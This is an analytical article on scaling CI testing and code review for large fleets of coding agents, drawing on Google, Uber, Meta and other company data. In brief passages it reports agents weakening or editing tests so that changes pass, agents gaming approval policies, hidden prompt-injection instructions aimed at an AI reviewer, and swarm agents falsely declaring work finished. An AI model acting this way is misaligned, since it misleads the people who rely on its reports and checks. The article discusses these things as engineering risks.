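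On an average day, TAP handled 800,000 builds and 150 million test runs for more than 13,000 projects. At busy times, a batch of up to 4.2 million tests started about every 45 minutes. Memory errors, machine failures and other infrastructure problems added delays, some as long as nine hours.

The paper also gives Google's rate of change as an average of one commit per second, which does not fit its own data. The sample contains just over 500,000 changes from 11 February to 11 March 2016, or about 17,000 a day (one every five seconds). The higher figure may be a peak rate or include changes that the sample leaves out. Dividing 150 million daily test runs by 17,000 daily changes gives nearly 9,000 runs per change, even with batching.

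Very few of those runs found anything. Memon and colleagues report that only 63,000 of the 5.5 million test targets affected by changes during the month ever failed. But their table lists about 131,000 targets that failed at least once, and 68,466 (1.23%) that both passed and failed for reasons other than flakiness. By either the 63,000 or the 68,466 count, only about one affected target in 80 to 90 revealed a new break or a fix.

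Breakages are rarer still when counted per run. Kondareddy and colleagues put the ratio of other results to new breakages at 40,000 to 1, though other figures in their paper imply anything from 16,000 to a million. A test is worth running before a merge if the chance that it finds a fault, multiplied by the benefit of finding that fault then rather than later, exceeds the machine time the run uses. An average test in the example takes 0.002 machine-hours, so if it finds a new fault once in 40,000 runs, finding each fault takes 80 machine-hours. Running that test before every merge is worthwhile only if catching the fault an hour or two sooner is worth more than that. Some tests fail far more often than the average, so a team can save a lot by working out which ones.

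### Running only some of the tests

Choosing tests from the build graph is the safest method, because it skips only tests that the change cannot affect. If the example's twelve areas have equal shares of the tests, a change to one area needs a twelfth of a full run, and the 2,000 machines fall to about 170. Changes to shared code reduce the saving. If one change in ten touches a library that every area uses, those changes need the full suite and the total rises to 350 machines, more than half of them for the shared-library changes. At Google, a single change could affect as many as 1.6 million targets.

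Memon and colleagues looked for a stricter rule by measuring how many dependency steps separated each test from the changed code. Tests more than ten steps away hardly ever broke. In a simulation, running only the tests within ten steps saved 42% of resources, and running only those within six steps saved 55%. They report that neither rule missed any breakages, but the six-step result is hard to reconcile with their finding that most real breakages were five to ten steps away. They chose and tested the cutoffs on data from the same month, and warn that the exact distance may not apply at other companies.

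A more precise method would record which lines of code each test runs, then select the tests that run the changed lines. Google rejected this because collecting the records would slow its tests too much, and frequent edits would soon make the records out of date. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) also warns that collecting such data can be too slow for large projects.

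Prediction uses information that takes less work to collect. A statistical model learns from past changes which tests tend to fail after which kinds of edit. It scores every test for each new change, and the system runs the tests with the highest scores. Google's model uses a test's recent failures, its programming language, the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the distance between the change and the test in the build graph. The author of a change can also help predict failures. In the 2016 data, one automated release tool caused breakages in 39 of its 42 changes, while several other tools did so in 10% to 16% of theirs. As with Uber's model, the author is a weaker signal when the same agent writes most of the changes.

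Most prediction models need a long record of test failures, and many teams don't have one. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that some projects keep test results for only a week or two. Flaky tests also make the records less reliable. In JabRef, an open-source reference manager, more than 90% of 1,065 test failures over 50 months were flaky.

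A model can also learn which tests to run first from the version history instead of from real test failures. When a developer edits some code and a test in the same commit, the model treats the two as related. In a trial on three projects of more than a million lines each, at BMW, the software-analysis company CQSE and GitLab, the model scored 0.88 on a scale that measures how early the failing tests come in the running order, where a random order scores about 0.5 and a perfect one close to 1. That nearly matched models trained on real failures.

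The method depends on commits that change related code and tests together. In a sample of 50 commits from each project, 88% scored at least four out of five both for how closely the code and tests were related and for keeping to one topic. Across the projects, between 25% and 75% of commits changed code and tests together. Even at 25%, the example repository would produce up to 300 usable changes a day, so training could start within weeks. But an agent that edits unrelated tests to make them pass would teach the model false links between code and tests.

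### Running tests on several changes at once

Batching saves machine time without leaving out any tests. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby, 2023) describes a method that reruns only the failed tests to find the change that broke a batch. The search therefore uses much less machine time than in the merge-queue estimates above, which assumed a full run at every step.

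Researchers replayed six weeks of changes at Ericsson and a month of Chrome test results, 276 million in all, while varying the number of machines. Testing changes in batches of four needed up to 72% fewer machines to return results as quickly as testing each change separately. Putting every waiting change into the next batch needed up to 91% fewer.

Fallahzadeh, Rigby and Adams later compared batching with test selection in *Contrasting Test Selection, Prioritization, and Batch Testing at Scale*, using data from two Google projects, one of them Chrome, and from JMRI, an open-source program for model railways. Test selection used up to 66% fewer machines but missed up to 55% of failures. Batching used up to 88% fewer machines and missed no failures.

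These are best cases, and the selection method was simpler than Google's. The 2023 simulation also assumed that a test fails in a batch exactly when it failed for at least one of the changes in the batch. It therefore left out cases where one change hides another's fault and cases where two good changes conflict and cause a new failure, both of which can happen in real batches.

Caching also helps, because Google's build system stores the result of each build step and reuses it when the inputs haven't changed. Tests run at the same version of the code can therefore share compiled files. Kondareddy and colleagues describe this benefit but don't measure it. They also report that if a compiler produces a bad file without reporting an error, the cache keeps the file, and later builds fail until the stored copy expires.

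The table compares how many machines the example repository would keep busy under each approach. The counts are based on the assumptions that a quarter of the tests take a quarter of the machine time and that searches after failed batches add little to that time.

| Approach | Machines busy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every test, two runs per change | 2,000 | Cost |
| Likeliest quarter of the tests for each change | 500 | Misses some faults |
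| Batches of four before merging | Just over 500 | Good changes wait while the system searches a failed batch |
| Only affected tests, with one change in ten affecting everything | 350 | Needs an accurate build graph |
| Only affected tests, with every change inside one area | 170 | Same, and few codebases divide so neatly |
| Every test once an hour, on merged code | 20 | Finds faults only after they merge |

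The option in the last row needs few machines because one run covers an hour's 50 changes. If the agents and the tests both double, it needs 40 machines, while the option in the first row needs 8,000. But the main branch will sometimes fail tests, and someone has to find the change responsible.

A team can apply the same idea to tests that run in several settings. Google now runs its software on two kinds of processor, x86 and Arm, and testing everything on both would roughly double the work. *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues) describes a scheme that runs each test on at least one of the two in the regular batches. It runs the remaining combinations shortly before release, which for many projects means about once a day.

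Across 44,000 projects, this cost about 25% less than running every test on both. About four more breakages a day took over 12 hours to detect, and fewer than 0.1% of attempts to release software failed because of a test that the regular batches had skipped. The detection times were compared before and after the launch, so other changes at Google could have affected the difference.

### Running the likeliest failures first

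Testing after merging works better the sooner it finds a breakage. By 2025 Google's full batches ran at most once an hour, and the demand for machines was still growing by a double-digit percentage each year. Kondareddy and colleagues proposed running smaller batches in between, which Google calls "speculative cycles". About every 20 minutes, the system would pick a recent version of the code, find all the tests that could have changed status, and run the 25% most likely to be newly broken. Unlike speculative testing in a merge queue, these cycles test changes that have already merged.

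The researchers trained and tested the model on three months of Google's records, which contain about 20,000 distinct breakages. They always tested it on later weeks than its training data, because a random split would have leaked information about the future. Three weeks of training data worked best. With less, the model had too few examples, and with more, old breakages seemed to make its predictions worse.

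Running the 25% of targets chosen by the model caught 85% of the breakages, while running a random 25% caught 56%. Random selection does this well because one bad change often breaks several tests, and running any of them can reveal it. If a change breaks three tests, a random quarter has a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of including at least one of them. The model did even better on changes that broke at least ten targets, which matter most because they disrupt more people. The full batches would still catch the other 15% later.

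The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37. The researchers calculated this drop from recorded data and the observed running times of both kinds of batch, rather than measuring it in a live experiment. Google has since put speculative cycles into use, but Henderson and colleagues' paper on the two processors doesn't give separate detection times for these cycles.

In the example repository, 50 changes an hour merge on top of a bad one until somebody notices it. That is 89 changes if noticing takes 107 minutes and 31 if it takes 37. These counts are slightly high because some of the changes would fail before merging. Agents that copied the code in the meantime would also have started from a broken version. Running all the tests every hour keeps 20 machines busy, and running a quarter of them three times an hour adds 15.

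### Finding and undoing the bad change

When a batch fails, the system must find the change that broke the test. Google calls this culprit finding. The usual method is again bisection, which here needs only one run per step, at the version halfway between the last pass and the first failure. With 89 candidates, this takes about seven runs of one test. The build graph can first be used to rule out changes that don't affect the test. In the example, this leaves seven or eight candidates, which take three runs.

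One random failure from a flaky test can make the search discard the half of the changes that contains the real culprit. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's remedy. The system estimates the probability that each candidate is the culprit and the probability that the failure was random. After every run, it updates these probabilities using the test's estimated flake rate.

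Suppose any one of four changes may have broken a test that also fails at random 10% of the time. The five possible explanations, one for each change and one for a random failure, each start with a probability of 20%. The system runs the test on the version just after the second change.

| Explanation | At the start | If the test passes | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 20% | 0% | 43% |
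| Change 2 | 20% | 0% | 43% |
| Change 3 | 20% | 33% | 4% |
| Change 4 | 20% | 33% | 4% |
| Random failure | 20% | 33% | 4% |

A pass rules out the first two changes, because the method assumes that broken code never passes. A failure only makes the other explanations less likely, since the test could have failed at random, whereas plain bisection would have ruled them out. The search continues until one explanation is almost certain. In practice, Google gives higher starting probabilities to changes closer to the test in the build graph.

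The researchers compared the methods on 13,600 breakages, of which about 40% were random failures. For breakages with a real culprit, the new method found it about 97.5% of the time and plain bisection about 96.1%. The new method's lead was much larger for random failures. The comparison may slightly favour the new method, because the answers treated as correct came from Google's own version of it and were then checked with extensive reruns.

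Automatically undoing the changes blamed for broken tests is riskier than the accuracy figures suggest. According to *SafeRevert*, Google's culprit finder was right for 99.54% of broken tests but for only 77.37% of the changes it blamed. A bad change tends to break many tests, so many correct searches lead to the same change, while the mistakes are scattered across different ones. For example, if 20 bad changes each break 50 tests, the finder runs 1,000 searches. If 99.5% are right, the five wrong ones may blame five different innocent changes. The system would then undo 25 changes, 20% of which were sound.

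Without safeguards, Google would have wrongly rolled back 20 to 130 changes a day, out of 300 to 500 in total. Authors whose changes are rolled back have to investigate failures in tests they don't own. Earlier rollback systems were so inaccurate that core library teams opted out of them.

Google's simplest safeguard is to undo a change only if at least ten broken targets are attributed to it. In two weeks of recorded data, that rule caught 26.3% of the bad changes, and 1.5% of its rollbacks were wrong. A model that also used test flakiness, the size of the change and similar signals caught 55.7%, and 0.5% of its rollbacks were wrong. Flakiness was the most useful signal. As of the 2025 paper, Google still limited automatic rollbacks to changes that broke at least ten targets.

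So a person or an agent would still have to deal with at least 44% of bad changes. Rolling back quickly also matters, because a change is only simple to undo if later changes haven't edited the same code. Agents might tolerate wrong rollbacks better than people, since they can resubmit at once. But an agent that takes a wrong rollback as evidence that its change was bad may rewrite correct code, as it may after a flaky test fails.

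### Uber's rule and Google's

Uber tests every change with those ahead of it before merging, so that the main branch stays green. Google tests what it can before merging, in what Henderson and colleagues call a "best-effort" mode, and relies on finding and undoing the rest. (Individual Google teams have used merge queues too.)

*SafeRevert* argues that guaranteeing zero breakages with a queue becomes infeasible at the industry's highest rates of code change. Adding machines shortens a test run only until it takes as long as its slowest test. After that, as changes arrive faster, batches grow, conflicts within each batch increase, and authors have more work monitoring their changes in the queue.

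The argument is strongest against queues that batch changes. Uber's queue doesn't batch, and in the replay it came within about 30% of the ideal time at 500 changes an hour. But Google merges tens of thousands of changes a day, and even 20,000 a day is more than 800 an hour, which is beyond the highest rate in Uber's replay. Nobody has published a test of an always-green queue at that rate. Machine costs also apply to any queue.

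How well Google's approach would work elsewhere depends on how many bad changes get merged. Google's 20,000 breakages in three months come to about 220 a day, so at most about 1% of its changes break a test after merging. In the example repository, 1% would be one breakage every two hours. If each lasts 107 minutes before detection and another 30 before the rollback, then by Little's law an average of 1.14 breakages are live at once (0.5 per hour × 2.28 hours). If breakages arrive at random, the chance that none is live at a given moment is e^−1.14, or 32%.

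The table repeats this calculation for other rates and for one of the twelve areas, assuming each breakage affects only one area. Google reports 30 minutes as its fastest rollback, so the real shares would be lower.

| Merged changes that break a test | Whole repository green, detection in 107 minutes | Same, 37 minutes | One area green, detection in 107 minutes | Same, 37 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
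| 1% | 32% | 57% | 91% | 95% |
| 5% | under 1% | 6% | 62% | 79% |
| 10% | under 1% | under 1% | 39% | 63% |

At 1%, an agent would find its area broken 5% to 9% of the time. Google's approach is tolerable at that rate because most breakages don't affect most teams. At 10%, with the slower detection, the agent's area would be broken more than half the time.

The example repository would probably be near the bottom of the table if it merged changes without testing them together, because by the earlier estimate 6.5% to 9.5% of its changes have a real conflict with another pending change. Google's rate may be much lower because its changes conflict less often than Uber's, or because its tests before merging catch more. A team can find out which applies to its own agents by counting how many changes fail in the queue after passing alone.

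At 50 changes an hour, the example team can apply Uber's rule within each area. Running the affected tests on every change would keep 170 to 350 machines busy. The team could then follow Google for everything else, running the full suite every hour and a quarter of the tests every 20 minutes, which would take another 35 machines. Slow tests, repeats on a second kind of processor, and tests many steps from the changed code are better suited to running after merging. Fast, reliable tests that often catch faults should run before merging, because a fault that gets merged can stop every other agent in the area.

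This arrangement becomes more expensive as the fleet grows. With ten times the agents and ten times the tests, testing before merging would take 100 times the machines, or 17,000 to 35,000, while the two kinds of run after merging would take about 350. To avoid needing that many machines, the team would have to divide the code into smaller areas, run fewer tests on each change, or accept a main branch that fails its tests more often.

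## Deciding which changes people must review

More machines can shorten the wait for tests, but not the wait for a person to read each change before it merges. In the example repository, 1,200 changes a day would reach reviewers. The number that people need to read depends on what review is meant to achieve.

### What review is for

Google began requiring code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, whereas most teams expect review to find faults. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports this aim from an interview with the early employee who introduced the practice. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code. In the paper's survey of 44 engineers about a recent change, only two said the reviewers' comments had found a bug.

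Review also assigns responsibility, because an approval records that a second person agreed to the change. At Google, developers typically need at least one such approval before they can merge.

A program can look for faults in a change, but people don't learn how the code works from its approval. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* argues that a team that automates fault-finding needs another way to keep people informed. Honeycomb has built bots that tell engineers which changes are going live. A person also still needs to be responsible for each change. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the engineer who ships a change there is responsible for the outcome even when an AI system approved it.

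### Review before agents

Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million changes that Google's developers reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. Most changes had one reviewer, and the median change altered 24 lines. The median review took under four hours, compared with 15 to 20 hours in three Microsoft projects and 24 hours in another study of Microsoft.

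Google's logs from late 2016 show that the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Dividing that by the median of four changes a week gives about 39 minutes per change. This figure is rough because the two medians come from different periods and the hours include time spent by people who read a change without approving it.

At Meta, the median diff in early 2021 waited a few hours for review, but the slowest quarter could wait as long as a day. Meta (2022) described several attempts to speed up review. Suggesting the next diff to each reviewer raised the number of review actions per day by 17%, and automatic reminders cut the average wait by 7%. Reminders had more success at Microsoft, where *Nudge* (2020) reports that they cut the completion time of overdue pull requests by more than 60% on average.

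Reminders help when reviewers have spare time but have forgotten a change. They don't give reviewers more time to read, so they can't do much once more changes arrive than people can read. Meta also worried that pressure for speed would encourage reviewers to approve changes without really reading them, so it tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a diff.

### How many agents one reviewer can serve

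Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer can spend three hours a day on reviews. That reviewer can handle 12 changes a day, which is the output of one agent in the example, so the 100 agents would need 100 reviewers. If people review only a fifth of the changes, the fleet needs 20 reviewers.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* describes a ten-minute routine for reviewing an agent's change, while Google's medians imply a review almost four times as long.

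| Basis | Minutes per change | Changes per reviewer per day | Agents served if people review everything | Agents served if people review a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's routine, three hours a day | 10 | 18 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| The example, three hours a day | 15 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Google's medians, three hours a day | 39 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Google's medians, 2.6 hours a week | 39 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

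Three hours of reviewing a day is already a lot, since *The End of Code Review* (2026) puts reviewing at 10–15% of working hours in large organisations, or about an hour a day. Reviewing one agent's work at the pace of Google's median developer in 2016 would take 15 people.

Agents can also submit changes outside reviewers' working hours. If people review five days a week and agents submit changes on all seven, the team needs 40% more reviewers than the table implies. If all the reviewers work the same eight hours, 800 changes pile up in the other sixteen. Many would be hours behind the main branch by the time somebody approved them, which makes breakages more likely, as Uber's data showed.

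Agents' changes may also need more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. If each round took 15 minutes, the reviewer in the example would review just under 11 changes a day.

### What happened when agents arrived

The longest study of review under agent load is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company aimed to double its merged pull requests per engineer and reached that target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also doubled. Within months of the company setting its target, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals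 without comments.

Reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat. This may be because closer human review would not have caught much more, or because some faults take longer to surface than the study lasted. The company is anonymous, so this evidence may overlap with the companies' own accounts below.

Code review also fell behind at Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that developers there submitted 51% more diffs a month than a year earlier, with about twice as much code in each, or roughly three times as much code per developer. Agents accounted for over 80% of the growth. A falling share of diffs got a review within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

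*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at Assembled, a customer-support software company, rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026. Pull requests there had also grown to 2.5 times their earlier size. Salesforce's code volume rose by about 30%, and *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) reports that its pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines.

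Dropbox has had the same experience on a smaller scale. Okumura (2026) writes in *Beyond code generation* that faster coding moved the pressure to review queues, CI, release coordination and production. Dropbox's agent platform, Nova, writes about one in 12 of its pull requests, including migrations and repairs to flaky tests. A person makes the final judgment before any of that code reaches production. Nova's pull requests add at most about 9% to the number people would otherwise review, far less than the load in the example. Dropbox now tracks review turnaround, first-run test passes, defects and rework alongside the number of pull requests, but Okumura gives no figures for them.

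### How many agent changes nobody reviews

In public repositories, many agent changes merge without a record of human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent pull requests that merged in May and early June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. It found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, though each agent had only a few dozen pull requests on average.

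*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a lower share. In the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests merged with no human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. Merging unreviewed code is evidently a long-standing practice in open source.

A review may also come from another program. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests received some review, but 58% of those had been reviewed only by agents. That leaves about 30% of all the agents' pull requests with a recorded human review.

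These counts depend on who is considered the author. If a developer starts an agent, reads its change and merges it, that can count as an independent review of the agent's work or as an author checking their own work. People can also read a change without leaving a record. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible exchange between person and agent in 79% of 364 merged pull requests, but someone may have read some of those carefully and found nothing to correct.

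### Having people review everything

A team can keep requiring human approval for every change. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* describes a team that put more effort into review when AI-generated changes began to pile up. The team reports that it maintained its velocity and that its members shared knowledge better. This is one team's account of its own work, but it is a reminder that a team might want more from review than faster merging.

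At the example's volume, the team would need 100 reviewers, who might stop reading carefully. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* examined a period when every pull request needed a person's approval. Over half got that approval without a comment, and 18% got it in under five minutes. Approving a large change within five minutes is probably careless, but a review without comments isn't necessarily so, since most of the Google changes from 2014 to 2016 also drew none.

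In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers become less careful with practice, using 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

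The researchers think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. However, the agents also improved during 2025 and the study did not measure code quality, so reviewers who approved more changes may have been right to do so.

### Letting AI review first

An AI reviewer can check a change before a person sees it. GitHub recommends using one to catch mechanical problems, such as missing error handling, so that the person can follow the most important path through the code. If this cut a review from 15 minutes to 10, each reviewer could keep up with 1.5 agents instead of one.

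The evidence that AI review saves time is weak. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company. Those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews, and some worried about relying on it too much. The most overloaded developers may have adopted AI review first, which would hide a benefit.

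People also act on AI comments less often than on human ones. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions were adopted, a significantly higher share than for AI agents' suggestions. Some AI comments are wrong, and checking them takes time. At Honeycomb, an AI reviewer reported a "high-severity race condition" in a cache. A senior engineer who knew the code saw that the cache held only directory names and that the fault could not occur. Someone less familiar with the code might have added unnecessary protections.

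The opposite mistake is to assume that the AI reviewer has already found every important problem. GitHub lists faults that are easy to overlook in agents' code, including weakened tests, new functions that duplicate existing ones, and code that passes every test but is wrong. For a bug fix, a reviewer can ask the agent for a test that fails on the old code. If the agent can't write one, it may not have understood the bug.

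### Ranking changes by risk

Reviewers can concentrate on the changes most likely to cause trouble instead of reading every change a little less carefully. Meta's Diff Risk Score is a statistical model that estimates how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues illustrate its use with an example in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

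At that setting, people in the example would review 120 changes a day, which takes ten reviewers. A flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one (0.6/0.1 against 0.4/0.9), so reviewers would see far more harmful changes in the same time than if they picked changes at random. However, the 1,080 changes that nobody reviews would still contain 40% of the harmful ones.

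A model that ranks risk well on people's code may also do worse on agents' code until its training data includes enough incidents caused by agents. Flagging a change doesn't guarantee a good review. While Vercel was testing its own risk classifier, one rollback followed an actual incident. The classifier had marked the change as high-risk, but a person had reviewed and approved it.

### Approving low-risk changes automatically

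The boldest version of this idea is to let a program approve low-risk changes. In 2022 Meta wrote that every diff must be reviewed "without exception", but it now has a system, RADAR, that merges some diffs with no human review.

RADAR first checks where a diff came from. If a program makes the same fixed edit across the codebase, people approve the program once instead of reviewing each diff. If an AI agent follows a stored set of instructions, its diff passes this check only if, over the past 60 days, diffs from those instructions caused no incidents and people rarely reverted or rejected them. The diff must then rank among the safest 20% by risk score, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record. Diffs that people wrote must, by default, rank among the safest 5%.

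A language model then reads the code. It must assign every edit to a category on a list of safe ones, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Each set of instructions also has a daily limit, and people have a short time to reject an approved diff before it merges.

By the time of the 2026 paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged over 331,000. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Much of that gap may come from how RADAR selects diffs. In the example above, the risk score alone, before any review, separated groups whose incident rates differed 13.5-fold, and RADAR takes only lower-risk diffs. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs at random. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff, which is impossible because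 a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that diffs with human reviewers took several times as long.

Smaller companies have reported similar results.

An AI system approves over 19% of Intercom's pull requests with no human reviewer. Separate agents check the description, the logic, the safety of the change and its fit with the company's guidance, and the system does not approve large changes. A pilot of just over 100 pull requests had no reverts. When none of *n* changes fails, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so this pilot shows only that the rate was probably under 3%.

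Intercom also reports that people reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend code and 5.39% of human-written backend code. These rates compare code by who wrote it, so they don't show whether AI approval is as good as human approval. People may also have kept the harder tasks for themselves.

Vercel uses a classifier to label each pull request as high-risk or low-risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. None of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review was later reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that were reviewed. Two reverts are too few to show whether skipping review affects the revert rate. The median time to merge was 0.5 hours without review and 2.3 hours with it.

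Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and reviewers raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6%. But the classifier marked only 92% of security-related changes as high-risk. The other 8% could merge without human review unless one of Vercel's fixed rules caught them.

At Assembled, two AI reviewers from different companies read each change, and a third agent applies the approval policy. Three weeks after the full launch, automatic approvals made up 43% of merges. The company merged 2.4 times as many pull requests as before it adopted agents, and reverts stayed at 0.8% of pull requests. Wang cautions that the period is too short to judge the effect on bugs.

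In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes, while merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes.

All these companies chose which changes to automate and then reported on their own choices. Their results are good evidence for automating the easiest changes, but they can't show how much a team could automate before faults increased.

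*The End of Code Review* argues that a human review already costs more than the faults it catches. Part of its case is that agents' reviews are instant and "deterministic", meaning that the same change always gets the same result. But Vercel describes its own classifier as probabilistic, and the paper leaves out what reviewers learn by reading code. Adams and colleagues considered this loss of learning at Meta and judged the trade-off favourable for now, because RADAR's diffs differ from those people usually review. They warn that this may change as RADAR covers more.

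An approval policy also changes what people submit. At Assembled, engineers began writing smaller changes with better evidence of testing, because those qualified under the policy. Wang watched heavy users for signs that they were gaming the system. Agents that see why a program rejected their changes could adapt too, including by learning which problems it misses.

An attacker could also hide instructions for the reviewing model in a change. Vercel removes invisible characters from the text, gives its model no tools, and never lets it approve changes from first-time contributors. Even so, a successful attack could get one harmful change approved as low-risk.

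### Honeycomb's merges and incidents

Honeycomb has published the fullest record of how incidents change as merges increase. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. By June, AI had contributed to at least 82.6% of new lines. Honeycomb did not approve any changes automatically during this period.

| Period | Incidents in the quarter | Incidents, compared with 2024 | Merges, compared with baseline | Incidents per merge, compared with baseline |
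|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quarter, 2024 | 18.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| January to March 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times | about 2.5 times | about 0.7 times |
| April to June 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times | about 2.5 times | about 1.2 times |

After the first quarter, incidents seemed to be growing more slowly than merges, but the second quarter reversed that. The two quarters together had 85 incidents, compared with about 92 if incidents per merge had stayed at the baseline. Random variation alone could move a quarterly count by six or seven, so these counts don't clearly show that the average change became safer or more dangerous.

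Several caveats apply. The 2.5 is a rough multiplier that matches the growth in peak-day merges, and the average day has about half as many merges as the peak. Total merges were roughly twice the 2025 level on a later count that excludes routine bots, which makes incidents per merge in the second quarter 1.4 times the baseline. Merge freezes lowered the numbers in May. Honeycomb also hired engineers, reorganised teams and moved people to new products during the same months, and some AI-written changes replaced work people would have done by hand.

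Honeycomb says that none of the incidents was a spectacular failure caused by AI. Its hourly releases limit how long a bad change stays live, and engineers can switch off new features without undoing the whole release. On a typical workday it reverts one to three of about 70 merges. It also reports that the extra incidents strained the teams that handled them.

Honeycomb's weekday averages imply about 2,700 merges from April to June, or roughly one incident for every 50 merges. At that rate, the example repository would have 24 incidents a day if it merged all 1,200 of its daily changes. This is only an indication, because not every incident comes from a code change and companies define incidents differently. But it suggests that a fleet can need more people to handle incidents even when its changes are as good as the ones people wrote before.

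Other companies may have done worse than Honeycomb. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites industry data from March 2026 in which incidents per pull request rose by 243% and merges without review rose by 31%. Honeycomb credits its stability to good engineering practice, but in Osmani's figures disciplined teams fared as badly as the rest. Honeycomb's numbers can't settle the disagreement because there is no comparison group.

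### A review policy for the example repository

For one reviewer to serve five agents, a program would have to approve 80% of changes. None of the companies above that reported program approvals as a share of all changes had reached 80%.

| Changes approved without a person | Company with that share | Changes left for people each day | Reviewers needed | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
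| 0% | Honeycomb | 1,200 | 100 | 1 |
| 19% | Intercom | 972 | 81 | 1.2 |
| 43% | Assembled | 684 | 57 | 1.8 |
| 58% | Vercel | 504 | 42 | 2.4 |
| 80% | None of these | 240 | 20 | 5 |

The table probably understates the number of reviewers, because the changes left for people are the hard ones. If those take 30 minutes each, even the 80% policy would need 40 reviewers. The cost of the AI reviews matters much less. At Assembled's estimate of $3.57 an attempt, reviewing all 1,200 daily changes would cost about $4,300, and Vercel's simpler classifier would cost about $65.

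The team could start by approving changes to documentation and tests automatically, then add other kinds of change as evidence builds up. Changes to tests need some care, because an agent can weaken a test to make a failing change pass. A person should still review changes to payments, permissions, stored data and the approval system itself. For changes in between, the team could copy another part of Meta's system, which lets some diffs merge at once and has a person review them afterwards. This removes the wait for review, but people still have to read the diffs, and a fault found after merging is harder to undo.

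Whatever the policy, people should also review a random sample of the changes that the program approved. With 960 automatic approvals a day, a 2% sample is about 19 changes, or just under five hours of reading. After 16 days the team would have checked about 300. If none had a serious fault, the true rate of such faults would probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to nine or ten a day.

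## Letting commits fail: what agent swarms show

The limits described so far come from checking changes, either before they merge or soon afterwards. In 2026 several teams loosened those checks and let large groups of agents, often called swarms, commit straight to a shared branch. The swarms committed code much faster than a merge queue would have allowed, until they ran into other limits.

### Cursor's browser

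Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a swarm write a web browser called FastRender in Rust. The browser was a research project, never intended for users. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several swarm designs that failed before one worked.

A single agent lost track of the work and kept announcing success far too early. In the first multi-agent design, agents of equal rank used a shared file to record who was doing what, and each had to lock the file before editing it to prevent simultaneous writes. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or didn't understand what it was for, and 20 agents got only as much done as one to three.

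A lock, like a merge queue, limits how much work can pass through it in a given time. If it holds 20 agents to the output of three, each agent must be keeping the lock for about a third of the time a task takes, and a 21st agent would only add to the waiting.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting. But Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal rank avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits, so the project went for long periods without progress.

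Dividing the work by role eventually helped. In one early version, a planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent handed out the tasks, and the slowest worker held everyone up. In another, a single agent planned, delegated, reviewed and merged. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

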